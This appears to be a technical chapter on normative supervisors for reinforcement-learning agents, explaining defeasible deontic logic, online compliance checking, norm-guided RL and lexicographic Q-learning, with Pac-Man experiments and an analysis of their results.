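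Even the small Pac-Man maze, with 20 by 11 cells, could require thousands of rules. A ghost is in range of a move if it is within one cell of where the move would take the player. Listing every combination of 220 positions, five actions and five nearby cells in advance would require up to 220 × 5 × 5 = 5,500 rules for each ghost. Neufeld and colleagues found it faster to generate only the rules relevant to the current positions whenever those positions changed. Other code also has to calculate the distances, as it must for the one-metre limit in the traffic example, because DDL can reason about *near* but cannot measure distance.

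DDL also lacks disjunction. A rule's consequent is a single literal, so "the driver must stop or pull over" has no direct translation. The designer can invent a proposition, *yield*, make it obligatory, and add constitutive rules under which stopping and pulling over each count as yielding. This is enough to tell whether a driver has complied, but it does not help with disjunctive facts. Suppose camera data show that the shape ahead is either a pedestrian or a cyclist, and the norms require drivers to stop for both. It follows that the driver must stop, but DDL cannot derive this. It cannot represent the disjunction as a fact, and neither rule applies because neither *pedestrian* nor *cyclist* is established. The labelling function has to output one of the two labels or a broader one such as *roaduser*, which needs its own norm.

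Legal texts often define terms through one another. If a designer encodes these circular definitions, the literals involved may receive no tag. A supervisor that forbids an action only when the prover derives a prohibition would treat the missing result as permission. The prover reports no contradiction here, so the designer has to look for literals that should have a tag but lack one.

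## From a state and an action to a list of violations

The normative supervisor translates the agent's situation into a theory for the theorem prover SPINdle. SPINdle returns a long list of tagged literals, and the supervisor uses the tags to determine which of the agent's available actions comply with the norms. In the 2021 version, Neufeld and colleagues placed the supervisor between the module that identifies the trained agent's current state and the policy that picks an action.

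### One pass through the supervisor

Each time the agent enters a new state, the supervisor goes through five steps:

1. It turns the labels of the state into facts. In Pac-Man these are the positions of the player and the ghosts, and whether each ghost is vulnerable. As Neufeld points out, this requires a labelling function but no model of how the environment behaves.
2. It turns the norms into rules, and includes only the definitions that are relevant in the current state.
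3. It adds the non-concurrence rules. Each action excludes every other, so an agent with five actions needs 5 × 4 = 20 of them.
4. It runs SPINdle on the resulting theory.
5. It reads the conclusions about the available actions. If one action is obligatory, it returns that action alone. Otherwise it deletes every forbidden action from the list and returns the rest.

The agent then takes the action with the highest Q-value among those returned. Suppose the Q-values are 40 for going north, 35 for going east and 10 for stopping. If only going north is forbidden, the agent goes east. This method, called online compliance checking, leaves the Q-values unchanged, so a designer can change the norms without retraining the agent.

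Sometimes no action is left. Every available action may be forbidden, or conflicting norms may have kept the prover from returning a full set of conclusions. The supervisor then looks for the least bad action. For each available action *a*, it adds O(*a*) to the theory as a fact, as if the agent had a duty to take that action, and runs SPINdle again. This time it ignores the tags and reads the log, where it counts the rules that applied and the rules that were defeated:

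$$\text{score}(a) = \#\text{applied} - \#\text{defeated}$$

Adding a duty to take action *a* defeats any rule that forbids *a*, so an action that breaks more rules gets a lower score. For example, an action that one rule forbids scores higher than an action that two rules forbid, if all else is equal. When several actions tie for the highest score, the agent uses its policy to choose among them.

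*Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) takes inspiration for this score from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who considered conflicts between commands in the Vedas. His economy principle is to prefer the command that conflicts with the fewest others. The score ignores how serious each norm is. It also depends on how the designer writes the norms, so splitting one ban into two rules makes breaking it count twice.

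Whenever the supervisor uses this fallback, it also saves a report of the game state and the available actions. These reports made it possible to find out where the remaining violations came from.

### Vegan Pac-Man

In the arcade game Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze and eats food pellets while avoiding ghosts. The version in these tests has 97 food pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange, which move at random. The player earns 10 points for each food pellet and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 point per time step. Colliding with a ghost ends the game and subtracts 500 points. The maze also contains two power pellets, which make the ghosts "scared" for a while. Pac-Man can eat scared ghosts for 200 points each. Eating both ghosts after each power pellet adds 800 points, which raises the maximum score from 1,370 to 2,170.

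In 2019, Noothigattu and colleagues introduced the vegan version, in which Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. It is a good test of norms because the forbidden act earns points. Neufeld and colleagues also tried a "vegetarian" version in which only the blue ghost is protected.

Pac-Man does not know where a ghost will move next, so the supervisor forbids any move that could lead to eating a scared ghost. It also forbids stopping if a scared ghost is in an adjacent cell, since the ghost might move into Pac-Man's cell.

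The tests used two trained policies. The "safe" policy had learned to avoid all ghosts because its training did not distinguish scared ghosts from dangerous ones. The "hungry" policy had learned to hunt scared ghosts. In the 2021 tests, each covering 100 games, the hungry policy ate 1.70 ghosts per game without the supervisor and none with it. Its share of games won rose from 87% to 92%. The 2022 tests used 250 training episodes and 1,000 games each:

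| Norms | Policy | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game (blue / orange) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Safe | 90.5% | 1,208 | 0.007 / 0.06 |
| None | Hungry | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| Vegan | Safe | 91.4% | 1,217 | 0.005 / 0.015 |
| Vegan | Hungry | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 / 0.02 |
| Vegetarian | Hungry | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.00 / 0.79 |

The supervisor cut the number of ghosts eaten by the hungry policy from about 1,740 to 43 in 1,000 games, and the agent won almost as often as before. Its average score fell by 398 points, about 339 of them from uneaten ghosts. Detours and delays probably account for much of the rest. The count of zero in the 2021 test came from 100 games, which are too few to rule out an occasional violation.

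These results are close to those of Noothigattu and colleagues, whose agent learned during training not to eat ghosts. Over 100 games, it averaged 0.03 ghosts eaten and a score of 1,268.5 per game. However, a low ghost count means little if the agent plays badly. A random agent without a supervisor ate only 14 ghosts in 1,000 games, but won none of them.

### Where the violations remained

According to the reports, nearly all the vegan agent's violations happened when it was trapped between two scared ghosts. It could move towards either ghost or stay still, and it risked eating one whichever it chose. In one of the 2,000 supervised vegan games, a single ghost trapped it in a dead end. Both situations are normative deadlocks, states in which every available action violates the normative system.

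Neufeld and colleagues offer a proof that no other kind of deadlock can occur in the vegan game. They argue that two ghosts cannot block every direction if Pac-Man can move in three or four. This assumes that each ghost blocks only one direction, which is true in corridors one cell wide. In an open area, a ghost diagonally next to Pac-Man is within one cell of two of the cells Pac-Man could move to, so the supervisor would forbid both moves. At a three-way junction, a second ghost in the cell on the remaining side would block the third direction, and the supervisor would forbid stopping as well.

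In the vegetarian games, Pac-Man could also eat the protected blue ghost if both entered a power pellet's cell at the same moment. The game makes the ghost scared before determining which of them eats the other. The supervisor had correctly found no violation when it checked Pac-Man's move, because the ghost was not yet scared and no rule forbade the move.

In response, Neufeld and colleagues added a norm against entering the dangerous cells when a ghost is near. In the 2021 tests, the agent went from eating one blue ghost in 100 games to eating none, while its win rate fell from 94% to 87%. In the 1,000-game tests, the agent ate no blue ghosts even without the extra norm, so those tests cannot show whether the norm helped. Neufeld and colleagues attribute the absence of violations to the longer training, since a better player has no reason to enter the dead end, which contains no food.

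Stricter norms can prevent violations but also make the agent win far less often. Ghosts become scared only when Pac-Man eats a power pellet, so forbidding the vegan agent to enter the cells with power pellets eliminated ghost-eating, but it also reduced the share of games won to 13.9%. Pac-Man can win without power pellets, but the agent had not learned to play without them. When the forbidden zones also covered nearby food pellets, winning became impossible.

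Two further tests used strong permissions. The supervisor recorded whether Pac-Man had already eaten a ghost, and if he had, a defeater lifted the ban on eating ghosts for the rest of the game. Under the "all-or-nothing" norms, one violation lifted the ban for all ghosts, while under the "switch" norms it did so only for ghosts of the same colour. In 1,000 games, the all-or-nothing agent committed 55 violations but ate 97 ghosts, because eating later ghosts was permitted. The switch agent committed 57 violations and ate 68 ghosts.

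Neufeld and colleagues consider these violation counts significantly higher than in the ordinary vegan game, where the agent ate 43 ghosts under the same policy. They suggest that the rewards for eating permitted ghosts led the agent into situations where it could not avoid eating a forbidden one. This is plausible, but with counts this small, a difference of 12 or 14 could be due to chance. The permissions worked as written, and the gap between ghosts eaten and violations shows why a supervisor has to judge an act by the norms in force at the time.

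### Testing whether the action is forbidden

The supervisor in these tests treated an action as a violation if the prover could derive a prohibition on it. Neufeld made this definition explicit in 2024 by writing down the set of compliant actions in a state s:

$$A_C(s) = \{\, a \in A(s) \mid Th(s,\mathcal{N}) \nvdash +\partial_O \neg a \,\}$$

A(s) is the set of actions available in s, Th(s, 𝒩) is the theory built from the state and the normative system, and ⊬ means "does not prove". An action complies unless the prover can show that it is forbidden.

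The definition only works if every norm eventually leads to a conclusion about one of the agent's own actions. With the natural translation of the jaywalking norms, the prover cannot derive O(¬*jaywalk*), so jaywalking remains in the set of compliant actions. The original supervisor therefore needed a rule that derives a prohibition on jaywalking from the prohibition on lawbreaking.

The same device fails for obligations, since one way of meeting an obligation is enough. Neufeld demonstrates the problem with a game in which a merchant carries goods across a map to a market. Bandits may attack in dangerous areas, and the merchant can then fight, try to escape or unload its goods. One norm requires it to negotiate when attacked, and unloading counts as negotiating. Neufeld then supposes that singing counts as negotiating too. If obligations are passed down in the same way as prohibitions, the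 rules are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{duty}: &\quad \textit{danger}, \textit{attacked} \Rightarrow_O \textit{negotiate} \\
\text{unloading}: &\quad O(\textit{negotiate}), \textit{attacked} \Rightarrow_O \textit{unload} \\
\text{singing}: &\quad O(\textit{negotiate}) \Rightarrow_O \textit{sing}
\end{aligned}
$$

When bandits attack, the merchant has a duty to negotiate. The unloading rule turns this into a duty to unload, and the singing rule turns it into a duty to sing. But the merchant can take only one action at a time, so under the non-concurrence rules each duty forbids the other action. The two duties conflict, although the original norms do not, because they allow the merchant to do either.

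Ranking one rule above the other would remove the conflict, but it would also forbid a good way of negotiating. Without a ranking, the prover can derive neither duty. It then cannot derive a ban on fighting, which would have to come from a duty to do something else, so fighting would count as compliant. Dropping the non-concurrence rules does not help, because they are the only source of that ban.

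The designer could instead list every action that does not count as negotiating and forbid each one during an attack. This gives the right verdicts, but the designer would have to revise the list whenever the definition of negotiating changed or the merchant gained a new action, and the reason for using a prover was to avoid such revisions.

### Testing whether an obligation is unfulfilled

Neufeld's 2024 definition no longer asks whether the action itself is forbidden. It adds the action to the theory as a fact and looks for obligations that remain unfulfilled:

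$$viol(s,a) = \{\, \neg l \mid Th(s,a,\mathcal{N}) \vdash +\partial_O\, l \ \text{ and } \ -\partial_C\, l \,\}$$

Here *l* is any literal. A violation occurs when the prover can prove that *l* is obligatory but cannot prove that *l* is true. The agent's action complies if the set of violations is empty.

Counts-as norms can now keep their natural form, whether they concern states or actions. For the merchant they are $\textit{unload}, \textit{attacked} \rightarrow_C \textit{negotiate}$ and $\textit{sing} \rightarrow_C \textit{negotiate}$. The non-concurrence rules also become statements of fact, such as $\textit{unload} \rightarrow_C \neg\textit{sing}$. Whatever the merchant does during an attack, the prover derives the duty to negotiate. If the merchant unloads or sings, the prover derives that it is negotiating, so there is no violation. If it fights, the prover cannot derive that it is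 negotiating, and the set contains $\neg\textit{negotiate}$.

The supervisor finds the violations by running SPINdle once for the chosen state and action, then checking every literal in the theory for the two tags. It can check abstract terms like *negotiate*, so it no longer has to trace each duty or prohibition back to a particular action. Two rules that forbid the same thing produce only one violation, because the set of violations contains literals, not rules.

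The hospital example, in which opening file X violates patient privacy, works in the same way. Let *open* be the action of opening the file and *breach* a violation of privacy:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{ban}: &\quad \Rightarrow_O \neg\textit{breach} \\
\text{file}: &\quad \textit{open} \rightarrow_C \textit{breach}
\end{aligned}
$$

If the agent opens the file, the derivation is:

1. *open* is a fact, so the file rule gives $+\Delta_C\, \textit{breach}$. Privacy has been violated.
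2. The ban has no antecedents and no opponent. This gives $+\partial_O \neg\textit{breach}$: there is an obligation not to violate privacy.
3. The opposite of ¬*breach* is definitely provable, so ¬*breach* receives $-\partial_C$.

The literal ¬*breach* is obligatory but not provable, so *breach* goes into the set of violations. The 2021 definition would not have included this violation without a special rule extending the ban on *breach* to *open*, because the prover cannot otherwise derive O(¬*open*).

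### When the absence of proof is a breach

Suppose the agent instead waits and leaves the file closed. The file rule does not apply, so nothing establishes *breach*. But the ban still makes ¬*breach* obligatory, and no constitutive rule establishes ¬*breach* as a fact. The prover therefore again tags ¬*breach* as $-\partial_C$, and the definition counts waiting as a violation of privacy.

The theory needs one more rule to prevent this:

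$$\text{default}: \quad \Rightarrow_C \neg\textit{breach}$$

This makes the absence of a breach the default. When the agent waits, no rule opposes the default, so the prover derives ¬*breach* and finds no violation. When the agent opens the file, the strict file rule overrides the default, and the violation remains. The red-light theory needs the same kind of rule for *proceed*, or the prover would find that a driver who waits at the light violates the ban on proceeding.

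Adding *breach* to the vocabulary of the labelling function would not be a good substitute. Neufeld's theory contains the negation of every proposition in that vocabulary that is false in the current state. No breach has occurred before the agent acts, so ¬*breach* would be a fact. Opening the file would then make both *breach* and ¬*breach* definitely provable, and the supervisor would find no violation because it could prove the obligation had been met. Terms defined by counts-as norms should therefore stay out of the vocabulary and get a default rule instead.

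Neufeld's merchant is also forbidden to enter dangerous areas. This ban needs no default because being in a dangerous area is a label, so when the merchant is elsewhere, the theory already contains the fact that it is not in danger.

Neufeld's definition covers every provable breach, where *l* is obligatory and ¬*l* is provable, since a proof of ¬*l* means that the prover can refute *l*. It also finds a violation when the merchant fights. A definition that counted only provable breaches would miss that violation, because no rule concludes ¬*negotiate*, though it would correctly find no violation when the agent waits, even without the default.

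If every defined term has a suitable default, the two definitions usually agree, but they differ when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a driver has a duty to be safe, and because of a faint sensor echo the prover can't establish either *safe* or ¬*safe*. Neufeld's definition counts this as a violation, while the alternative does not. Penalising the driver may be sensible where an accident would be serious, but it is harder to justify for minor duties that are difficult to verify.

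The definition also limits how norms can refer to violations. As Neufeld notes, a failure to prove something cannot trigger another rule in DDL. The supervisor can detect that the merchant has not negotiated, but a rule that imposes a further duty on merchants who do not negotiate would never apply without a default for ¬*negotiate*.

If the labelling function misses a true proposition, treating that proposition as false can make the supervisor report a false violation of a duty or miss a real violation of a prohibition. Suppose a robot must keep a door locked, and the labelling function fails to report that it is locked. The theory then contains ¬*locked*, and the supervisor finds a violation even though the door is locked. If the robot is forbidden to enter a restricted area and the labelling function fails to report that it is inside, the supervisor treats the robot as outside and misses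 the violation.

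## Turning the prover's verdict into a penalty

Online compliance checking corrects an agent after training, when it may already have settled on a plan that the norms do not let it complete. Neufeld gives the example of a self-driving car whose route runs through private property that it may not enter. The supervisor checks only the next action, so it does not intervene until the car reaches the private road. The car then has to turn back and find another route, although it could have taken a lawful one from the start. Suppose the private road is 10 minutes from home and the lawful route from home takes 15 minutes. A car that planned around the ban would arrive in 15 minutes, while the corrected car would take 10 + 10 + 15 = 35 minutes.

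Neufeld later made the example harder by making the road that leads to the private road one-way. At its end the car may not drive on or reverse, so it is in a normative deadlock. The supervisor can still pick the lesser violation, but the car could have avoided both violations by turning off earlier.

Norm-guided reinforcement learning (NGRL) addresses this by running the supervisor during training. The agent can still break norms but receives a penalty each time, so it can learn which routes lead to violations.

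### Two reward functions

NGRL keeps the penalty separate from the reward for the task, which we can call x. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The agent takes an action a in state s and receives the task reward R_x(s, a).
2. The supervisor builds a theory for this step and runs SPINdle on it.
3. If the action violates the normative system, the supervisor returns a penalty. Otherwise it returns zero.
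4. The agent uses the task reward to update one Q-function, Q_x, and the supervisor's number to update another, Q_𝒩.

Neufeld calls the rule in step 3 a non-compliance function:

$$R_{\mathcal{N},p}(s,a) = \begin{cases} p & \text{if } a \text{ violates } \mathcal{N} \text{ in } s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The penalty p can be any negative number. In the 2022 version, an action was a violation if the prover could derive a prohibition on it. The 2024 version uses the set of unfulfilled obligations instead. In both versions, the supervisor does less work than in online checking because it judges only the action the agent took. The penalty is the same however many norms the action breaks, so NGRL in this form cannot teach an agent to respect contrary-to-duty obligations.

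Neufeld adds this function to the original Markov decision process and calls the result a compliance MDP. Its tuple keeps the states, actions and transition probabilities but contains a pair of reward functions:

$$\langle S, A, P, (R_x, R_{\mathcal{N},p}) \rangle$$

The agent therefore faces a multi-objective learning problem.

Suppose the car turns into the one-way road and commits its unavoidable violation three steps later. With p = −1 and γ = 0.9, the Q-learning update passes the penalty back along the road, and the value of turning in settles at −0.9³ = −0.729. Staying on the lawful route has a value of 0, so the agent can compare the two values at the junction, where it still has a choice. However, the agent has to turn into the road and commit the violation during training to learn this, so NGRL suits agents that can make their mistakes in a simulator.

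### Which policy to look for

A policy that earns the most task reward may break many norms, and one that breaks none may earn very little. Neither is better than the other on both counts, and there may be many compromises between them. NGRL chooses among these by putting the norms first. A policy π\* is maximally compliant if no policy does better on the penalties from any state:

$$V^{\pi^*}_{\mathcal{N},p}(s) = \max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{\mathcal{N},p}(s) \quad \text{for all } s$$

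Several policies may meet this condition. The one to look for is the one that earns the most task reward among them, so if Π_𝒩 is the set of maximally compliant policies, it satisfies

$$V^{\pi^*}_{x}(s) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\mathcal{N}}} V^{\pi}_{x}(s) \quad \text{for all } s$$

Neufeld adapted both definitions from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, who used the terms "ethical" and "ethical-optimal".

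Let n^π(s) be the expected number of violating steps from state s onwards under policy π, with later steps discounted by γ. Neufeld proves that maximally compliant policies are those that minimize this number. A maximally compliant policy will still violate norms in an environment where every route breaks at least one.

Discounting can lead a maximally compliant agent to commit more violations in order to postpone them. With γ = 0.9, one violation now counts as 1, while two violations after ten and eleven steps count as 0.9¹⁰ + 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.66, so the agent would choose the two later ones. A discount factor closer to 1 weakens this preference for postponing violations, but any value below 1 leaves some of it.

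### Weighted sums and strict priority

An agent with two Q-functions needs a way to turn them into one choice. The common method is to add them up with a weight w on the norms:

$$Q_{\text{sum}}(s,a) = Q_x(s,a) + w \cdot Q_{\mathcal{N},p}(s,a)$$

The agent then takes the action with the highest sum.

The alternative is to rank the objectives, which Neufeld does with thresholded lexicographic Q-learning (TLQL). "Lexicographic" refers to the way a dictionary sorts words, in which the second letter matters only when the first letters are equal. Gábor and colleagues introduced the approach in 1998, and Vamplew and colleagues simplified it in 2011. Each objective i has a threshold C_i, above which further improvement no longer counts. To choose an action in state s, the agent does the following:

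1. Start with all the actions available in s.
2. Take the objective with the highest priority and compute min(Q_i(s, a), C_i) for each remaining action.
3. Keep only the actions for which this number is highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other objectives in order of priority, then pick any action that is left.

NGRL ranks the norms first, with a threshold of 0, and the task second, with no upper limit. Penalties are never positive, so Q_𝒩 is never above 0 and the threshold leaves it unchanged. The agent keeps the actions with the highest Q_𝒩 and, from those, chooses the one with the highest Q_x.

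Suppose Pac-Man stands next to a scared ghost that he must not eat, the penalty is −1, and the Q-values are as follows:

| Action | Q_x | Q_𝒩 | Sum with w = 1 | Sum with w = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat the ghost | 300 | −1 | 299 | 50 |
| Take a detour | 120 | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Wait | 95 | 0 | 95 | 95 |

TLQL rules out eating the ghost and then ranks the detour above waiting. A weighted sum gives the same result with w = 250, but with w = 1, Pac-Man eats the ghost.

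Under TLQL's strict priority, an agent will give up any amount of task reward to avoid the smallest chance of a violation. The delivery robot at the red light would wait as long as the light stayed red, even if the light were broken. Neufeld acknowledges that a task is sometimes important enough to justify a violation, and that the method does not allow for this.

A threshold below 0 would loosen the priority. With C_𝒩 = −0.5 and a penalty of −1, an action with a 30% chance of an immediate violation and no risk of later ones has a Q_𝒩 of −0.3. That is above the threshold, so the action ties with a safe one and the agent chooses between them by task reward.

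### Why the size of the penalty drops out

Neufeld's theorem is that a policy which is maximally compliant for one penalty is maximally compliant for every other. The proof is short. Each violating step costs p, so the value of a policy is the penalty times the discounted number of violating steps:

$$V^{\pi}_{\mathcal{N},p}(s) = p \cdot n^{\pi}(s)$$

For another penalty q, the number of violating steps is the same, because the policy and the environment have not changed. Hence

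$$V^{\pi}_{\mathcal{N},q}(s) = q \cdot n^{\pi}(s) = \frac{q}{p} \cdot V^{\pi}_{\mathcal{N},p}(s)$$

Both penalties are negative, so q/p is positive, and it is the same for every policy and state. Multiplying every policy's value by the same positive constant does not change which value is largest, so a policy with the highest value under p also has the highest value under q. This scaling does not involve the task rewards, so the best task policy among the maximally compliant ones also stays the same.

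The theorem applies fully to TLQL with a threshold of 0, because TLQL then only compares values of Q_𝒩 with one another. In the table, a penalty of −0.01 or −1,000 would rule out eating the ghost just as a penalty of −1 does. The result also holds while the agent is still learning if the estimates of Q_𝒩 start at zero. A penalty ten times as large then makes every estimate ten times as large after the same experience, so the ranking of the actions does not change.

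With a threshold of −0.5, the size of the penalty does matter. If the penalty is −10, the action with a 30% chance of a violation has a Q_𝒩 of −3, which is below the threshold, so it is excluded.

The theorem gives much less help with weighted sums. It identifies the policies that are best on the norms alone, whereas a weighted sum compares penalties with task rewards. Let π be the best maximally compliant policy and ρ a policy that breaks more norms from state s. The sum favours π only if

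$$w \cdot |p| > \frac{V^{\rho}_x(s) - V^{\pi}_x(s)}{n^{\rho}(s) - n^{\pi}(s)}$$

The right-hand side is the extra task reward that ρ earns for each extra violation. Only the product of weight and penalty matters, so doubling one and halving the other changes nothing. Eating a ghost in Pac-Man earns 200 points, so with a penalty of −1 and a weight of 1, the agent still gains 199 and will eat the ghost. The product's magnitude has to exceed about 200 to deter it. It can need to be far larger when the risk of a violation is small. If a shortcut saves 20 points and carries a 1% chance of a violation, a maximally compliant agent must refuse it, but an agent that maximizes the weighted sum will refuse it only if w·|p| exceeds 20 / 0.01 = 2,000.

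A finite environment has finitely many policies that assign one action to each state, so the right-hand side has a largest value, and any product above that value is sufficient. This agrees with the result, which Neufeld takes from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, that a suitable weight exists. To find the weight, Neufeld refers to their method, which uses convex hull value iteration. Standard value iteration needs the environment's transition probabilities, which a Q-learning agent usually lacks.

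Neufeld's experiments fix the penalty at −1 and do not report the weight, so the claim that the magnitude is irrelevant rests on the proof, which is enough for TLQL. With the weighted sum, the designer has to choose the weight instead of the size of the penalty, but this is the same decision.

### Benevolent Pac-Man

The experiments used a small version of Pac-Man on a 5-by-3 grid, with one blue ghost that moves at random, one power pellet and 11 food pellets. Scoring is the same as in the full-sized game. Clearing the maze in the fewest possible steps without eating the ghost earns 500 + 110 − 11 = 599 points.

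The norms do not mention a ban on eating ghosts. Pac-Man has a duty to be benevolent, eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and eating the blue ghost counts as eating a person:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{duty}: &\quad \Rightarrow_O \textit{benevolent} \\
\text{cruelty}: &\quad \textit{eat\_person} \rightarrow_C \neg\textit{benevolent} \\
\text{personhood}: &\quad \textit{eat\_blue} \rightarrow_C \textit{eat\_person}
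\end{aligned}
$$

Under further definitions, moving into a scared ghost's cell counts as eating the ghost. As in the first supervisor, the implementation used rules that extend prohibitions to concrete actions. In practice the norms have the same effect as the vegan rule, but the prover must apply several definitions to reach a verdict on a move.

Neufeld trained an ordinary Q-learning agent and two NGRL agents for 9,000 games each and tested them on 1,000, with and without online checking:

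| Agent | Online checking | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | No | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| NGRL, weighted sum | No | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| NGRL, TLQL | No | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | Yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| NGRL, weighted sum | Yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |
| NGRL, TLQL | Yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

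Under online checking, the ordinary agent had the same problem as the car at the private road. It had learned to hunt the ghost, but the supervisor stopped it at the last moment, and it lost more than half its games. The same checks did not harm the NGRL agents, because they had learned to play without eating the ghost.

NGRL alone cut the number of ghosts eaten to a sixth, but it did not produce a maximally compliant policy. An agent can avoid every violation by never eating the power pellet, yet the two NGRL agents each ate 142 ghosts in 1,000 games. Neufeld concludes from these identical figures that the agents had converged to the same policy, but that policy can't have been the optimal one described in the theory.

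Most of the 142 violations were avoidable, because online checking reduced them to one. The remaining violation was the kind of power-pellet collision that the supervisor had also missed in the vegetarian games. Too little training is a likely cause of the others. If Q_𝒩 starts at zero for every action, a forbidden move that the agent has never tried looks as lawful as a permitted one.

The full version of the paper adds a test in which a new norm explicitly permits Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost. This norm removed the penalty, and after training with it, both NGRL agents matched the ordinary agent exactly, winning 68.5% of games with a score of 441.71 and eating 0.851 ghosts per game.

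### What the learner can see

The small maze suits tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for every combination of state and action. The full-sized maze has far too many states for that. There Neufeld used linear function approximation, which estimates a Q-value as a weighted sum of features:

$$Q_\theta(s,a) = \theta_1 f_1(s,a) + \dots + \theta_n f_n(s,a)$$

A feature f_i might be the number of ghosts within one step of Pac-Man. Learning consists in adjusting the weights θ_i, so experience in one state also changes the estimates for similar states. Both ghosts now counted as persons. After 300 training games and 1,000 test games, the results were:

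| Agent | Online checking | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game (blue / orange) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | No | 90.8% | 1,545.91 | 0.823 / 0.846 |
| NGRL, weighted sum | No | 91.9% | 1,228.40 | 0.019 / 0.015 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | Yes | 91.1% | 1,216.41 | 0.002 / 0.041 |
| NGRL, weighted sum | Yes | 90.4% | 1,204.47 | 0.000 / 0.021 |

In this maze, unlike in the small one, online checking did not reduce the ordinary agent's share of wins. The agent ate 34 ghosts in 1,000 games with NGRL alone, 43 with online checking alone, and 21 with both. Neufeld concludes from the first two figures that NGRL is more effective, presumably because the agent learns to avoid places where two scared ghosts can trap it. The difference of nine ghosts could easily be due to chance, but the advantage of combining the methods over online checking alone is more convincing.

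TLQL is missing from the table because its agent never left the starting position. Staying there was the only way to avoid all risk of a violation, and under strict priority avoiding that risk outweighed any points the agent could earn by moving. The definition of maximal compliance requires this behaviour, which makes the agent useless for its task.

In a further test, the norms permitted Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. The weighted-sum agent ate only 18 blue ghosts in 1,000 games. The prover's verdicts were correct, but the agent's features counted nearby ghosts without distinguishing their colours, so it could not learn to treat them differently. When Neufeld split the feature into one for each colour, the agent ate 813 blue ghosts and 20 orange ones, won 94.4% of its games and scored 1,423.87 on average. A designer therefore has to match the features, as well as the labels,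 to the norms. Neufeld warns that this manual work could become unfeasible in complex environments.

Training on penalties also loses some advantages of online checking. When the norms change, the agent has to learn again from scratch. Q_𝒩 stores only one number for each state and action, so it doesn't show which norm produced that number. If a trained agent misbehaves, an auditor can run the prover on that state and action to confirm the violation, but the result won't show why the agent learned to commit it.

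### Planning with only the lawful options

TLQL did not work with function approximation, and tabular learning does not scale. In *Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a master's thesis at TU Wien, Schiehl (2023) tried to keep the priority of norms while using neural networks, with learning algorithms taken from Skalse and colleagues. The normative reward is minus the number of violations the supervisor finds. Schiehl also made two further changes to how the agent learns and chooses.

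The first change corrects a possible flaw in how the agent values its options. Suppose a left turn leads to food worth 50 points, and a right turn leads to a scared ghost worth 200. Turning right is lawful as long as Pac-Man does not eat the ghost, so both turns have a Q_𝒩 of 0. The ordinary update for Q_x uses the most rewarding action in the next state, which is eating the ghost, so the right turn gets a value of 180 with γ = 0.9. The agent therefore turns right, refrains from eating the ghost and earns no points.

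Schiehl restricts the maximum to the actions that the norms leave open:

$$Q_x(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\, Q_x(s,a) + \alpha\left(R_x(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a' \in \Delta(s')} Q_x(s',a')\right)$$

Here Δ(s′) contains the actions with the best Q_𝒩 in the next state. The right turn now gets no credit for a ghost that Pac-Man will not eat, and the agent turns left. Neufeld specifies that each Q-function in TLQL learns from its own reward, but not which future actions the update for Q_x takes into account.

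The other change is a tolerance τ. An action stays in Δ if its Q_𝒩 is within τ of the best, so a tiny difference between estimates no longer excludes it. This matters for neural networks, whose estimates are never exactly equal. But with a fixed tolerance, the size of the penalty matters again, because multiplying all penalties by ten affects the choice of actions in the same way as dividing τ by ten.

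Schiehl tested these methods in the small maze with the benevolence norms, with five copies of each agent, 19,000 training games and 1,000 test games per copy. The ordinary agents had no norms to follow. The averages were:

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games | Time to train and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, tabular | 81.8% | 525.70 | 586.2 | 4 minutes |
| Ordinary, neural network | 94.5% | 734.62 | 993.2 | 40 minutes |
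| Lexicographic, tabular | 95.5% | 556.00 | 37.4 | 16 minutes |
| Lexicographic, neural network | 95.0% | 545.49 | 1.2 | 7.8 hours |

Four of the five lexicographic networks ate no ghosts, and the fifth ate six. The best one won all 1,000 games with an average score of 597.05, two points below the maximum for an agent that eats no ghosts. The tabular version won more games, scored higher and violated the norms less often than its ordinary counterpart. According to Schiehl, the penalty taught it to avoid ghosts altogether, which also kept it alive. When it did eat a ghost, it won only 38% of the time, perhaps because it had rarely been in that situation during training.

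Schiehl also compared the agents after 9,000 training games, as many as Neufeld used. The lexicographic tabular agent won 82.9% of its games and ate 118 ghosts, hardly different from NGRL's 82.0% and 142. The lexicographic network won 98.7% and ate no ghosts. In this maze, the neural network made much more difference than the new update rule.

The 2022 results should be treated with some caution because they give only one set of figures per method. Schiehl's five ordinary tabular agents had identical settings, yet their share of wins ranged from 68.0% to 90.0%. NGRL's improvement from 68.5% to 82.0% lies within that range and could be luck. The fall in ghosts eaten from 851 to 142 is less likely to be luck, since none of the five ordinary agents ate fewer than 290.

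A separate test put Pac-Man in a corridor with two ghosts, two power pellets and no food, so he could not win. The norms required him to be benevolent, but if he was not, eating the orange ghost was preferable to eating the blue one. The lexicographic tabular agent stood still in every game and lost without eating a ghost. When Schiehl removed the option of standing still, every move led to a violation, and the agent always ate the orange ghost.

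### Failure in the larger maze

The neural networks did badly in the full-sized maze. After 9,000 training games, the ordinary network won 17.1% of its games and ate 1,080 ghosts in 1,000 games. The lexicographic network, which took about a day to train and test, won 3.0% and ate 1,188. After training, it was no more compliant than an agent with no information about the norms, and its violations had increased during training.

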